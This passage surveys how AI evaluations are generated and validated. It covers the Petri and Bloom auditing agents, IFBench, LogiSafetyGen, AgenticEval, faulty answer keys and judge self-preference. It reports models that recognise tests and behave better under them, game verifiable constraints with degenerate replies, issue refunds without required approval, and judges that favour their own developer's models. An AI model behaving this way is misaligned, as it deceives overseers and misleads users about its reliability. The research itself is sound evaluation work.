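Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom by instructing models to show ten unusual traits, such as flattery, and comparing each with the same model without the instruction. Bloom distinguished the two versions for nine of the ten traits. The exception was self-promotion, and when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the model without the instruction also showed this trait at a high rate.

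This is a fairly easy test. The researchers used the same description of a trait to instruct the model and to generate the scenarios, so the scenarios matched the behaviour well. A tendency learned in training may be subtler or appear only in situations the description doesn't suggest.

The researchers also labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared the labels with the scores of several judges. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the labels, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean the judge and the people ranked the transcripts in the same order). With only 40 transcripts, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.75 and 0.92. The researchers had refined the judge's prompt by studying this model's mistakes, which may partly explain its lead.

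Anthropic tried Petri on 14 target models with 111 seed instructions. Five models took turns as auditor and as judge, which gave 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores for each target. When the same judge scored the same transcripts twice in preliminary experiments, the two sets of scores typically correlated at between 0.75 and 0.85. GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than other judges did, which may reflect a bias towards its own developer's models. Averaging over several judges reduces the influence of any one judge but doesn't remove mistakes they share.

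Anthropic says the tool is valuable for its speed and breadth, but isn't primarily a benchmark or a substitute for careful human review. One reason is that the absolute scores depend on the mix of seeds. If half the seeds gave the target an opportunity to deceive a user, the average deception score would probably be higher than if only a tenth did.

### Current versions and use in system cards

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181, and tried to make the tests more realistic. Realism matters because many models can recognise a test and may behave better during one. In the first version, messages that the auditor wrote as a user contained the word "curious" 233 times as often as real users' messages did. The new version can use another model to review each of the auditor's actions and request a rewrite if the action seems implausible. Anthropic also rewrote older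 seeds to include more concrete background.

Together, the changes reduced the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%. However, the rewritten seeds often placed the opportunity to misbehave later in the conversation and surrounded it with ordinary material. Some target models missed it, which lowered their scores for taking drastic action without being asked. A lower score could therefore mean that the model never noticed the opportunity, which is not evidence that it would behave well if it did.

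Mitchell (2026) reported on 8 May in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that the nonprofit Meridian Labs had taken over development of Petri as version 3.0 came out. Anthropic said it made the change so that people would see the results as neutral. Version 3.0 separates the auditor from the target, so users can modify each independently. An add-on called Dish can run tests with the target's real system prompt and the software that normally surrounds the target. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists release 3.0.9. Bloom now has a version called Petri Bloom, which uses Petri to run its conversations.

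AI developers describe their tests of a new model in a document called a system card. Anthropic used early auditing agents to study behaviours such as scheming and self-preservation for the system cards of Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When it announced Petri 3.0, Anthropic said that Petri had been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK government's AI Security Institute has also made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models tend to sabotage AI research.

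### What stays fixed between runs

The methods differ in how much of a test stays the same when someone repeats it or applies it to another model.

| What stays fixed | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Every item | BigToM's 5,000 finished questions | Only the target model's answers |
| The template or specification | New BigToM stories or SHELF documents | The content and wording of the items |
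| The scenario | A Petri seed instruction | The conversation |
| The description of a behaviour | Bloom in its original form | The scenarios and the conversations |

Fixed items allow the most precise comparisons because every model faces the same easy and hard questions. If two models, A and B, each answer n questions, the variance of the difference between their scores is

(Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)) / n.

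Var(A) and Var(B) are the variances of each model's result on a single question, and Cov(A, B) measures how much the two models tend to succeed on the same questions. Suppose A answers 75% of 400 questions correctly and B 70%. If each model answers its own set of questions, the covariance is zero, and the 95% margin of error on the five-point difference is about 6 points. If they answer the same questions and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the margin falls to about 4.4 points, which is small enough to tell the models apart.

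The disadvantage of fixed items is that they can end up in the training data of later models, which may then answer from memory. Regenerating the items from a fixed template reduces this risk. SHELF, for example, can produce new documents with the same labels and tasks after a model's training has ended. But the new items may be easier or harder than the old ones, so a tester comparing an old model with a new one should run both on the new set.

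GPT-4 wrote the original stories in BigToM, which might have given it an advantage when it was tested on them. Gandhi and colleagues also had Claude 2 write a new set. GPT-4 scored about as well on the new stories as on the originals, and it outperformed Claude 2. This suggests that GPT-4's result didn't depend on having written the stories, although it is only one comparison.

Adaptive tests are harder to compare because the auditor's choices affect the result. Rollback gives the auditor several attempts, much as pass@k gives a model several attempts at a task. If each independent attempt has a 10% chance of producing a forbidden refund, at least one of five will succeed about 41% of the time. An auditor that stops early on one target and keeps trying on another can therefore make two equally safe models look different. Bloom omits rollback and prefilling for the sake of measurement, but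 its auditor still adapts what it says to the target's replies.

The choice of auditor can matter as much as the choice of target. In one experiment, Gupta and colleagues instructed a model to become more cheerful as a conversation went on. Its average score for this trait was about one point higher than the ordinary model's when GPT-5 was the auditor, but about six points higher with other auditors. The model that writes the scenarios also has an effect. When asked for questions to test political bias, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote the most that leaned towards the Democrats.

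Rankings may be more stable than scores, but not always. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by how much each model favoured itself when it was supposed to judge neutrally. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Agreement was 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts and 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation. It was only 0.38 when they varied how much the auditor reasoned, and chance could easily produce that level of agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias in nearly every configuration, so that finding is more trustworthy than the order of the other three.

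For these reasons, in *Petri Bloom*, Meridian Labs asks users to cite a result together with its full configuration. The tool's name isn't enough. In Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, for instance, the realism filter is off by default, so two teams using the same seeds and models could get different results if only one switched it on. Even with a complete configuration, another team can repeat the procedure but may not get the same conversations.

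Testers can keep more of an adaptive test fixed. Petri Bloom generates and saves the scenarios first, so a tester can edit them and use the same set for every target. The original Bloom can also send identical prompts to every model in tests with a single question and reply. Replaying an auditor's earlier conversation is less fair. If the auditor shaped its messages around one model's weaknesses, another model may do better because the messages weren't written for it.

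How much of the test to hold constant depends on the claim the tester wants to make. If an auditor finds one conversation in which the refund assistant pays $240 without approval, the shop has a fault to repair, even if the next run goes differently. If the shop wants to know which of two assistants breaks the rule more often, it needs to use the same scenarios, auditor and settings for both, and run enough conversations to average out the variation between them. Gupta and colleagues recommend exploring with Petri first, then measuring with Bloom.

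An auditor can also follow a strict script. Anthropic used Petri and 8,000 true-or-false logic questions to test whether models depend on their written reasoning. Following the seed instructions, the auditor asked a question, changed the target's reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer, and asked again with the altered reasoning in place. A program then compared the two answers, so no model judge was needed. Rebuilding the test in Petri took about 15 minutes, whereas building it from scratch had taken more than an afternoon.

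## Tests derived from written rules and scored by program

When a program can check a rule, tests generated from that rule don't need a model judge. A language model writes a situation in which the rule applies, and the program checks whether the target model followed the rule.

### Verifiable instructions

The simplest tests of this kind state the rule in the prompt. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark of "verifiable instructions" such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning the keyword "AI" at least three times. It covers 25 types of instruction in about 500 prompts, and a program scores every reply.

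By 2025, IFEval had become too easy. Even some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argued that models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraint types, and they built IFBench to test models on unfamiliar ones. It has 58 new constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, each checked by a Python function. The researchers created 300 prompts by adding these constraints to unpublished requests from real users, and people confirmed that each constraint suited its request. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%.

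No generator model wrote IFBench's requests, but one easily could, because the checking function depends only on the constraint and can score a reply to any request. Pyatkin and colleagues note that the developers of Nemotron-4 340B made training data by combining model-written requests with IFEval's constraints.

Scores on IFBench have risen unevenly. Ai2, which created the benchmark, reported in May 2026 that Grok 4.20 scored 82.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%. The leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, although one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, ranked near the top of a broader index of ability. Ai2 presents this unusual ranking as a sign that IFBench measures a skill other benchmarks miss. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* lists Grok 4.3 first, with 83.3%.

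The functions check whether a reply satisfies the constraint but not whether it answers the request, and this may also affect the ranking. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. They used IFBench's functions to check the constraints and had three model judges rate from 1 to 10 how well each reply answered the request. Models that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers, although they answered well without the constraints.

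In one test, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in its reply. It wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed. The judges gave this reply an average score of 2.00, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same request without the constraint.

Some loss of quality is unavoidable. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word, which will be worse than an ordinary recipe. But a model can include five numbers in a full explanation, so the loss of quality in DeepSeek's reply was avoidable.

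Yoon and colleagues also trained models using only the program's verdicts as rewards. Across five model configurations, average constraint satisfaction rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while the average rating for the answers fell from 4.51 to 2.96. A developer who looked only at constraint satisfaction would conclude that the models had improved at following instructions.

The wording of a rule also affects the score. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 100 tasks with a required word count. They changed only the sentence that stated this requirement, keeping the tasks, word counts and checking program the same.

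| Wording | Replies with exactly N words |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 54.9% |
| "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words." | 48.2% |
| "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N." | 36.7% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 33.8% |

In a comparison of eleven models, the wording "Use no word count except N" also reversed the order of 24.1% of the pairs that weren't tied, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced Claude Opus 4.8 in first place. If a generator model words the rule, its wording therefore affects how hard the test is. Testers comparing models should give them all the same sentences, preferably with several wordings of each rule.

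### From a regulation to a scored task

Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) built LogiSafetyGen to test whether models follow rules that the user doesn't mention, such as asking a manager before giving a customer a $240 refund. The system, described in *Evaluating Implicit Regulatory Compliance in LLM Tool Invocation via Logic-Guided Synthesis*, takes a regulation and a specification of the available tools and produces tasks with two scorers.

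It starts by having a language model, GPT-5-Mini, extract individual rules from the regulation and write each one as a formula in linear temporal logic, a notation for the order in which events happen. Each formula must follow one of two templates. One forbids an action until a check has taken place, and the other requires one event to be followed later by another. A program then deletes formulas that mention nonexistent tools, such as "verify_user" when the real tool is called "check_auth".

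Next, a program constructs a correct solution for each task. It adds one tool call at a time and rejects any call that can't run in the current state or that would break a formula. When it gets stuck, it goes back and tries another call. The finished sequence proves that the task can be solved without breaking the formulas, which avoids a common fault of generated tests, that some are impossible to solve.

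The program also produced more varied sequences than GPT-5-Mini did when Song and colleagues asked the model to write them directly. In the financial tasks, the program's sequences included 85.6% of the possible pairs of consecutive tool calls, compared with 23.4% for GPT-5-Mini's. In the smart-home tasks, GPT-5-Mini's sequences never used two of the ten safety tools.

Finally, the system deletes the safety steps from the solution, and a language model turns the remaining steps into a user's request. For example, a solution that creates a user, verifies the user and grants access becomes "Create a user and grant them access". Another model checks that the request is clear and doesn't hint at the deleted steps. Each solution produces a workflow request, which lists the steps, and a goal request, which describes only the result.

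The target model receives the request, the tool specification and the text of the regulation, and writes a Python program that calls the tools. One scorer compares the final state with the one the correct solution produces. The other scorer checks the sequence of calls against the formulas.

Song and colleagues used the system to make LogiSafetyBench, which has 240 tasks in 120 pairs. Its rules come from the EU's payment services directive, the US security rule for health information and a European security standard for connected home devices. The researchers tested 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several smaller open-weight models.

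The main score counts a task as passed only if both scorers accept it. GPT-5 scored almost perfectly on the financial tasks, which involve four safety tools. On the smart-home tasks, which involve ten, it passed 75% of the workflow requests but only 28% of the goal requests. With 40 tasks of each type, that 47-point difference has a margin of error of about 19 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

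The combined score doesn't show how many failures broke a rule. Song and colleagues call completing a task by breaking a rule an "unsafe success", and they argue that goal requests push models towards this. Their example is Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose rate of unsafe success on the healthcare tasks rose significantly with goal requests. But many failures were ordinary mistakes. With goal requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash misused the tools in 80% of the smart-home tasks, so its low score there is weak evidence about its willingness to follow rules.

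Yu and colleagues reported outcomes and procedural checks separately in CXBench, and most runs that reached the right outcome failed the procedural checks.

### The refund rule as a formula

The shop's rule is that the assistant must not refund more than $100 before a manager approves. Let *a* mean that a manager approves the refund at a given step, and *r* that the assistant issues a refund above $100 at that step. In the first of Song and colleagues' templates, the rule becomes

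¬((¬a) U r).

The symbol ¬ means "not" and U means "until". The inner part, (¬a) U r, is true if a large refund (*r*) happens at some step and approval (*a*) happens at no earlier step. The outer ¬ makes the whole formula true only when the log contains no large refund without prior approval.

The table applies the formula to three logs. The task scorer passes a log if the customer has received $240 by the end.

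| Log | Steps | Task scorer | Rule scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1. Look up the order. 2. Ask the manager. 3. Manager approves (*a*). 4. Refund $240 (*r*). | Pass | Pass |
| B | 1. Look up the order. 2. Refund $240 (*r*). 3. Manager approves (*a*). | Pass | Fail |
| C | 1. Look up the order. 2. Ask the manager. 3. Tell the customer to wait. | Fail | Pass |

In log A, the approval comes at step 3 and the refund at step 4, so (¬a) U r is false and the formula is true. In log B, the refund comes at step 2 with no approval at step 1, so (¬a) U r is true and the formula is false. Log B is an unsafe success, which a check of the final state would miss.

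Log C contains no large refund, so it can't contain a violation of the rule. An assistant that never issued refunds would always pass the rule scorer, much as an idle agent passes the impossible tasks in τ-bench, but the task scorer detects this problem.

Suppose two assistants each satisfy both scorers in 28% of runs. In all the remaining runs, the first pays out money without approval and the second keeps customers waiting. The shop would have to stop the first from making payments, but it could safely leave the second running while improving the service. The shop can tell the two assistants apart only if it records each scorer's verdict separately.

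LogiSafetyGen couldn't produce this exact test from the shop's policy, because its formulas cover the order of tool calls but not the values passed to them. The shop would have to either write its own program to mark each refund above $100 as *r* or give the assistant a separate tool for large refunds, so that the tool's name identified them.

### Regulations turned into questions

Many rules concern what a model writes, and a log of tool calls is little help in checking whether the model followed them. *AgenticEval* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) describes a system that turns a regulation into groups of related questions. GPT-4.1 divides the regulation into individual rules, searches the web for examples and writes guidance on what an answer should and shouldn't contain. Gemini 2.5 Pro then writes a group of questions for each rule.

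One group tests the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques. The open question asks for a sign-up and cancellation process for a streaming service that uses methods including "psychological nudges" to keep as many subscribers as possible. The target model should refuse and recommend an honest design. Another version presents the request as research on consumer protection, to see whether this persuades the model to comply. The group also contains a multiple-choice question, a true-or-false question and a question about an image of a cancellation process.

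The fixed answers help to show whether a model that breaks a rule can recognize violations of it. For example, a model may correctly mark hidden cancellation buttons as unacceptable but still design them for a user who claims to be a researcher.

After each round, GPT-4.1 compares passing and failing answers and plans harder questions, which Gemini then writes. Wang and colleagues ran three rounds on 11 models, using the AI Act, a risk-management framework from the US standards agency NIST, and principles from Singapore's financial regulator. GPT-5 had the highest average on all three documents. Its safety rate, the share of questions it passed, fell from 72.50% to 36.36% on the AI Act over the three rounds. Without the analysis of earlier answers, its final rate was 48.60%, which suggests that the analysis made the questions harder.

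GPT-5 didn't change between rounds, so the fall measures how much harder the questions became. The final figure is useful for finding weaknesses, but it doesn't estimate how often GPT-5 would break the AI Act in ordinary use.

The two systems rely on models to different degrees:

| Step | LogiSafetyGen | AgenticEval |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the regulation | Model, then human review | Model |
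| Deciding what counts as correct | Program, using the reviewed formulas | Model |
| Writing the request or question | Model, then human review | Model |
| Giving the verdict | Program | Model |

A program could mark AgenticEval's multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, but a model would still have written the answer keys. GPT-4.1 judges the open questions using written criteria. It still has to interpret both the criteria and the answer, so Wang and colleagues overstate the effect of the criteria when they describe them as making the judgement deterministic. When the researchers labelled 100 cases for each document, GPT-4.1's verdicts matched their labels 88% to 91% of the time.

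The evidence that the system had interpreted the regulations correctly was weaker. A comparison of the extracted rules found that those from the same part of a document were similar in meaning. This shows that the system had sorted the rules sensibly, but similar rules can all misstate the law.

One of their own examples shows the problem. The AI Act article prohibits manipulation only if it causes, or is "reasonably likely to cause", significant harm. GPT-4.1's version bans manipulation in general, "especially if" it could cause such harm, so a model can fail the test for something the article permits. Wang and colleagues say the system offers a technical interpretation and can't replace legal certification.

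### What a formal scorer leaves to judgement

Song and colleagues criticise model judges as inconsistent and biased, and present their formulas as a gold standard. A program applies a formula to every log in the same way, but someone has to translate the regulation into the formula first, and a mistake in the translation affects every verdict.

For the refund rule, GPT-5-Mini might choose the wrong template and write

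□(r → ◇a).

Here □ means "at every step", → means "if … then", and ◇ means "at this step or a later one". The formula requires an approval to follow every large refund. Log B would now pass because the manager approves after the payment, and log A would fail because the approval comes first.

The right template can also miss violations. If a manager approves a refund for the chair and the assistant then refunds $240 for the chair and $240 for an unrelated table, the original formula is still true, so the shop needs a separate formula for each order. An assistant could also split the $240 into three payments of $80, none of which counts as *r*. This breaks the rule only if the $100 limit applies to the whole order, which the shop has to decide before anyone can write the formula.

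Song and colleagues reviewed every formula themselves over three rounds and kept the 73.9% that all of them accepted. They regard this rate as confirmation that the translation works. But more than a quarter of the formulas were not accepted by everyone, which is a reason not to skip the review. The rate comes from one generator model and three regulations, so it could be quite different elsewhere. Agreement among researchers also doesn't guarantee that a court would read the regulation as they did, and reviewing the formulas can't reveal a rule that the model never extracted.

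Formulas still have advantages where they fit. People can settle how to interpret the rule before the test and publish that interpretation. If the shop corrects its formula, it can rescore all the old logs in seconds. It is much harder to find out which interpretation of the rule produced a model judge's verdict.

Rules about intent or reasonableness are harder to score by program. Suppose the shop forbids the assistant from pressuring customers into accepting store credit instead of a refund. A formula could include a symbol for "the assistant pressures the customer", but a person or a model would have to decide when that symbol is true. The AI Act's "reasonably likely" raises the same difficulty, because a log of what happened isn't enough to determine what was likely to happen.

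The shop could replace its rule with one that a program can check, such as "Don't offer store credit more than once". This rule would catch an assistant that keeps repeating the offer, but it would pass one that offers store credit once and falsely claims that refunds take six months.

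## Whether a generated test measures what it is meant to

Even with a correct rule and a flawless checking program, a score can be misleading if the test situations are poor. The generated customers may all be alike, or so obviously invented that the refund assistant can recognize them as fake. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that validity depends on the claim as well as on the test. In its example, solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that a model can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert, since reasoning also involves common sense and adaptability.

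For a generated test to support a claim, its answer key must be correct, and its difficulty must suit the models being compared, because a test that every model passes can't distinguish between them. Its items must also vary enough to cover the behaviour being tested, and its situations must resemble those the claim is about. A test can meet some of these requirements and fail others. For example, a thousand versions of "Please refund my $40 order", each with the key "$40 refunded", would have correct keys and a realistic situation but hardly any difficulty or variety.

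### Wrong answer keys

Wrong keys put a ceiling on scores. Let w be the share of items whose key is wrong, c the share of the remaining items that a model answers correctly, and m the share of the wrongly keyed items on which the model gives the same wrong answer as the key. The model's score is then

(1 − w)c + wm.

If 10% of the answer keys are wrong, a model that knows every answer scores 90%. A model that is right 98% of the time, and whose mistakes don't match the faulty keys, scores about 88%. A weaker model can score higher than both by making the same mistakes as the generator. If it gets 95% of the correctly keyed items right and repeats the generator's mistake on 80% of the others, it scores 85.5% + 8% = 93.5%, although it is right at most 87.5% of the time. If its developers then corrected those mistakes, its score would fall to 85.5%.

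*Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much shared mistakes matter. Seven language models wrote tests of mathematics and language understanding, and the study compared each model's results on its own tests with its results on human-written ones. To allow for differences in difficulty, it divided each score by the seven models' average score. On this scale, models scored an average of 0.103 higher on their own mathematics tests than on human-written ones, and 0.058 higher on their own language tests. If the average model scored 60%, a gain of 0.103 would equal about 6 percentage points.

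The researchers isolated the effect of the answer keys by keeping the human-written questions and replacing only the keys with the model's own answers. This raised the model's relative score in mathematics by 0.092. They attribute 67% of the advantage in mathematics and 80% in language understanding to wrong keys, and the rest to the model's choice of questions and writing style.

Estimates of the share of answer keys that are wrong range from under 1% to more than a quarter. The highest comes from MedCalc-Bench, which asks models to compute medical risk scores from patients' notes. To make the keys, GPT-4 extracted each patient's details from the notes and a program did the arithmetic. If GPT-4 misread the notes, the key could be wrong even when the program applied the formula correctly.

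Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro recompute the answer key for each of the 1,047 test cases five times without seeing the original. They accepted a new key only if at least four of the five runs agreed. They concluded that at least 27% of the original keys were probably wrong or impossible to compute from the notes. Physicians then worked out the answers for 50 of the cases in which the original and new keys differed most. The new keys matched the physicians' answers 74% of the time and the original keys 20% of the time. Because these were the most disputed cases, neither figure is an estimate for the whole benchmark.

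Ye and colleagues calculate that the original keys understated the accuracy of leading models by 16 to 23 percentage points. This is plausible because, under the formula, having 27% of the keys wrong would lower a perfect model's score by up to 27 points. However, a language model also produced the new keys, and the leading models may share some of its mistakes, so part of the apparent correction could be a new error in their favour.

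Other generated tests had better answer keys. Majurski and Matuszek reviewed 120 questions that a model had generated from textbooks and found that 111 were well formed and had correct answers. The other 7.5% had a fault, though with a sample of this size the true rate could plausibly be between 4% and 14%.

One of the faulty items asked what the protective film on stainless steel is made of. The answer key gave "chromium oxide", which is chemically correct. The reviewers marked it wrong because the textbook passage said only that chromium forms "an oxide layer". Whether this counts as an error depends on whether the test is meant to measure understanding of the passage or knowledge of steel.

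Human-written tests have wrong answer keys too, but they can be rare. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) examined the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems. Human reviewers judged about 30 of them invalid. Only about one of those had a wrong key, and nearly all the others were invalid because of faults in the automatic grading.

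Audits of generated tests need to make the same distinction. For *MIRROR* (2026), one of the researchers checked 420 items that language models had written and verified. The human and automated labels disagreed on 42 of them, but in 40 of these cases the program had failed to extract the response correctly, so the disagreements don't show that a tenth of the labels were wrong.

An audit can also miss errors in the answer key because the auditors don't check for them. For *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models handle misleading context, two people checked each of 150 items, and 149 passed. But the checkers assumed the source facts were correct, so the result shows only that the texts followed the intended design.

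A wrong answer key can spread because the makers of new benchmarks often copy items from older ones together with their keys. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) traced such errors back to source datasets. They also developed a statistical method for finding errors, based on item response theory, under which a question is suspect if able test takers fail it more often than weak ones. Of the items their method flagged, 81% had a wrong key or no single defensible answer, compared with 3% of the rest. Such methods can identify, with little effort, which items people should read first, but they are unlikely to reveal a mistake that all the strong models share.

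### Difficulty

People often rate generated items highly. Gandhi and colleagues had two members of their team rate whether BigToM's stories tested the intended behaviour, and the average ratings were 4.33 and 4.35 on a scale of 1 to 5. Outside participants rated 200 BigToM items above 50 that crowd workers had written for an older benchmark, and at least as highly as 50 written by researchers. All 200 were direct questions about what a person believes after seeing or missing a change, so the participants' ratings don't cover the harder items that require working backwards from an action.

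Results for reading comprehension questions have been similar. In *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items* (2024), human raters gave the top mark to GPT-4's questions considerably more often than to human-written ones.

High ratings don't guarantee that a test is hard enough. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo write new versions of two human-written reading tests, CondaQA (on negation) and DROP (on quantities). Their first prompts produced mostly invalid questions, so they rewrote the prompts over several rounds and added filters, which raised the share of valid questions to 72.8% for CondaQA and 88.7% for DROP. Sixteen specialists in language processing then compared the generated material with the originals and often preferred the generated versions.

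To compare difficulty, the researchers kept only questions that one of them had judged valid and for which at least two of three people gave the same answer. All five models scored higher on the generated questions, by 17 to 24 points on DROP and by less than half a point to 14 points on CondaQA. Because of the filtering, wrong answer keys are unlikely to explain these differences.

Gill and colleagues suggest that the generated questions are easier because they follow the guidelines so closely. Human writers interpreted the same guidelines in different ways and added their own touches, which made their questions less tidy but harder. Breaking the writing task into small steps for GPT-4-Turbo may also have simplified the questions. DROP's creators accepted only questions that an older language model, BiDAF, couldn't answer. The generated version had no such filter, so part of the gap on DROP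 may reflect the filter rather than the difference between human and machine writers.

Questions that are easy for language models aren't necessarily easy for people, so a tester has to try a test on models to find out how hard it is for them. In *LLMs in the Classroom* (2025), students averaged 74% on questions written with ChatGPT and 83% on questions their instructor wrote. *From Model to Classroom* (2025) found that generated reading questions for Portuguese schoolchildren were about as difficult as human-written ones and separated strong pupils from weak ones about as well.

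### Rankings

A test that is too easy can still be useful if it ranks models correctly. Salaudeen and colleagues use the term "criterion validity" for agreement with an established measure. Researchers often measure the criterion validity of generated tests by rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests rank the models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

Gill and colleagues found that the generated questions ranked the five models in the same order as the originals on DROP, but not on CondaQA, where GPT-4o rose from last place to first and Llama-3.3-70B fell from first to third. When a model had to answer a question correctly for all four versions of a passage to get credit, Llama-3.3-70B fell from first, with 51.2%, to last, with 36.4%. The researchers conclude that generated tests can't yet reliably replace human-written ones, even for comparing models.

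Majurski and Matuszek are more optimistic. They compared 13 models on questions generated from documents and on human-written questions about the same documents. The rank correlation between scores on the two sets was 0.91 for multiple-choice questions combined from several generators, but only 0.61 for open-ended questions. It also depended on which model wrote the questions. Multiple-choice questions by Llama 4 Maverick alone gave a correlation of 0.92, while those by the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B gave 0.25. GPT-4.1-mini wrote questions so easy that every model scored close to 100%, which made the models hard to rank.

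Excessive detail seems to have been one cause. The researchers found that generators that wrote very long questions tended to make them easier, perhaps because the extra detail helped the model recall the answer. In CondaQA, by contrast, the human-written questions were longer and harder. This may be because models answering CondaQA are given the passage, so a longer question is less likely to supply a fact they lack.

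There is reason to be cautious about the figure of 0.91, because a language model had rewritten most of the human questions to make sense without the passage and had added wrong options for the multiple-choice version. This may have made the two sets more alike, although the researchers got nearly the same results when they used other models for the rewriting.

Bommarito tested the claim again with SHELF in September 2026, this time on embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers that a program can compare. He ranked 24 of them by how well they supported sorting documents by subject. The ranking on SHELF's generated documents had a correlation of 0.87 with the ranking on passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, and 0.77 with the ranking on real library records. These figures are uncertain because they rest on 24 models, and their 95% intervals are 0.61 to 0.98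 and 0.43 to 0.96. The rankings on the two human-made collections were more closely correlated with each other, at 0.96.

The scores themselves differed between SHELF and the Gutenberg passages. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.88 out of 1 when Bommarito trained and tested it on SHELF, but 0.51 when he did the same with the Gutenberg passages. One reason is that the name of the subject appears more often in generated documents. It was in the first 200 words of 19% of them, compared with 6% of the Gutenberg passages. Deleting words related to the labels lowered the embedding models' scores on SHELF by about 3.4 points but barely changed the models' ranking.

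| | Gill and colleagues | Majurski and Matuszek | Bommarito |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Reasoning about a passage | Recalling facts without the passage | Sorting documents by subject |
| Models compared | 5 language models | 13 language models | 24 embedding models |
| Generated test easier? | Yes | Slightly on average, much easier with some generators | Yes |
| Same ranking? | Yes on DROP, no on CondaQA | 0.91 for multiple choice, 0.61 for open-ended questions | 0.77 to 0.87 |

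Both the tasks and the methods probably contribute to the disagreement. In Majurski and Matuszek's study, changing the question format or the generator was enough to produce a poor ranking, so the method matters. The choice of models also matters, because models that differ greatly are easier to rank. Their 13 models ranged from very small ones to GPT-4.1. On the original CondaQA, the best and worst of the five models were only 11 points apart, compared with 24 on DROP, so small disturbances could change the order more easily.

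Agreement between two tests' rankings is also unstable when only a few models are compared. In Bommarito's study, the correlation between the subject task and a harder task on the same documents was 0.45 after the first nine models and 0.82 after all 24. The reversal on CondaQA involved only five models, so it is a good reason for caution but doesn't reliably show how often generated tests misrank models.

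On this evidence, a generated test can usually distinguish a strong model from a much weaker one. It is less reliable for choosing between two models of similar ability, which is often the choice an organization has to make, and its scores shouldn't be treated as a measure of performance on real cases.

### Variety and bias towards related models

*Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) distinguishes test items that are redundant because their wording is similar from those that are redundant because they rank models in much the same way. "My chair arrived broken" and "There's a crack in the lamp you sent" share few words, but an assistant that handles one complaint will probably handle the other. Requests for refunds of $99 and $101 may be identical except for the amount, yet they fall on opposite sides of the shop's refund limit. A filter that removes items with similar wording would keep both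 complaints and might delete one of the refund requests, even though the requests are the more informative pair.

A capable model doesn't necessarily write varied questions. Majurski and Matuszek measured the average similarity between the questions each model wrote. Most models' questions were about as varied as human-written ones. GPT-4.1's were less varied, although they did well on clarity and correctness.

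Using several generators doesn't solve the problem if they all work from the same instructions. In a pilot for SHELF, eight models each wrote documents from the same 600 specifications. When Bommarito divided the documents at random into training and test sets, 598 of the 600 specifications had documents in both. A classifier could then do well on the test by recognising near-copies of its training documents. Keeping all documents from the same specification in one set fixed this.

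Repetition can also favour the model that wrote the test. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts for translation, translate one another's texts and score the translations. Although the prompt asked for varied topics, lengths and styles, each model's texts on different topics resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts. Most of the experiments used languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. In these, 22.3% of Gemini's texts and 5.8% of GPT-4.1's were so repetitive that the researchers classed them as degenerate. A model translated its own degenerate texts better than its competitors did.

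When one model wrote the texts and judged the translations, it ranked itself first in every case, averaged over four languages. To separate the two roles, Xu and colleagues compared the rank each model gave itself with the average rank the other two gave it. There were only three places, so a shift of half a place is large:

| Places gained by the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
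|---|---|---|---|
| It wrote the texts, and an independent program scored the translations | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| It wrote the texts and scored the translations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

These translation tests had no answer keys, so shared wrong keys can't explain the bias. One source is that models leave out what they can't do when they write tests. When asked for a text together with its translation, the models wrote texts that were easier to translate than when asked for the text alone. The bias may be smaller in English or French, where models write more varied texts. But leading models translate those languages almost perfectly, which makes any bias hard to measure.

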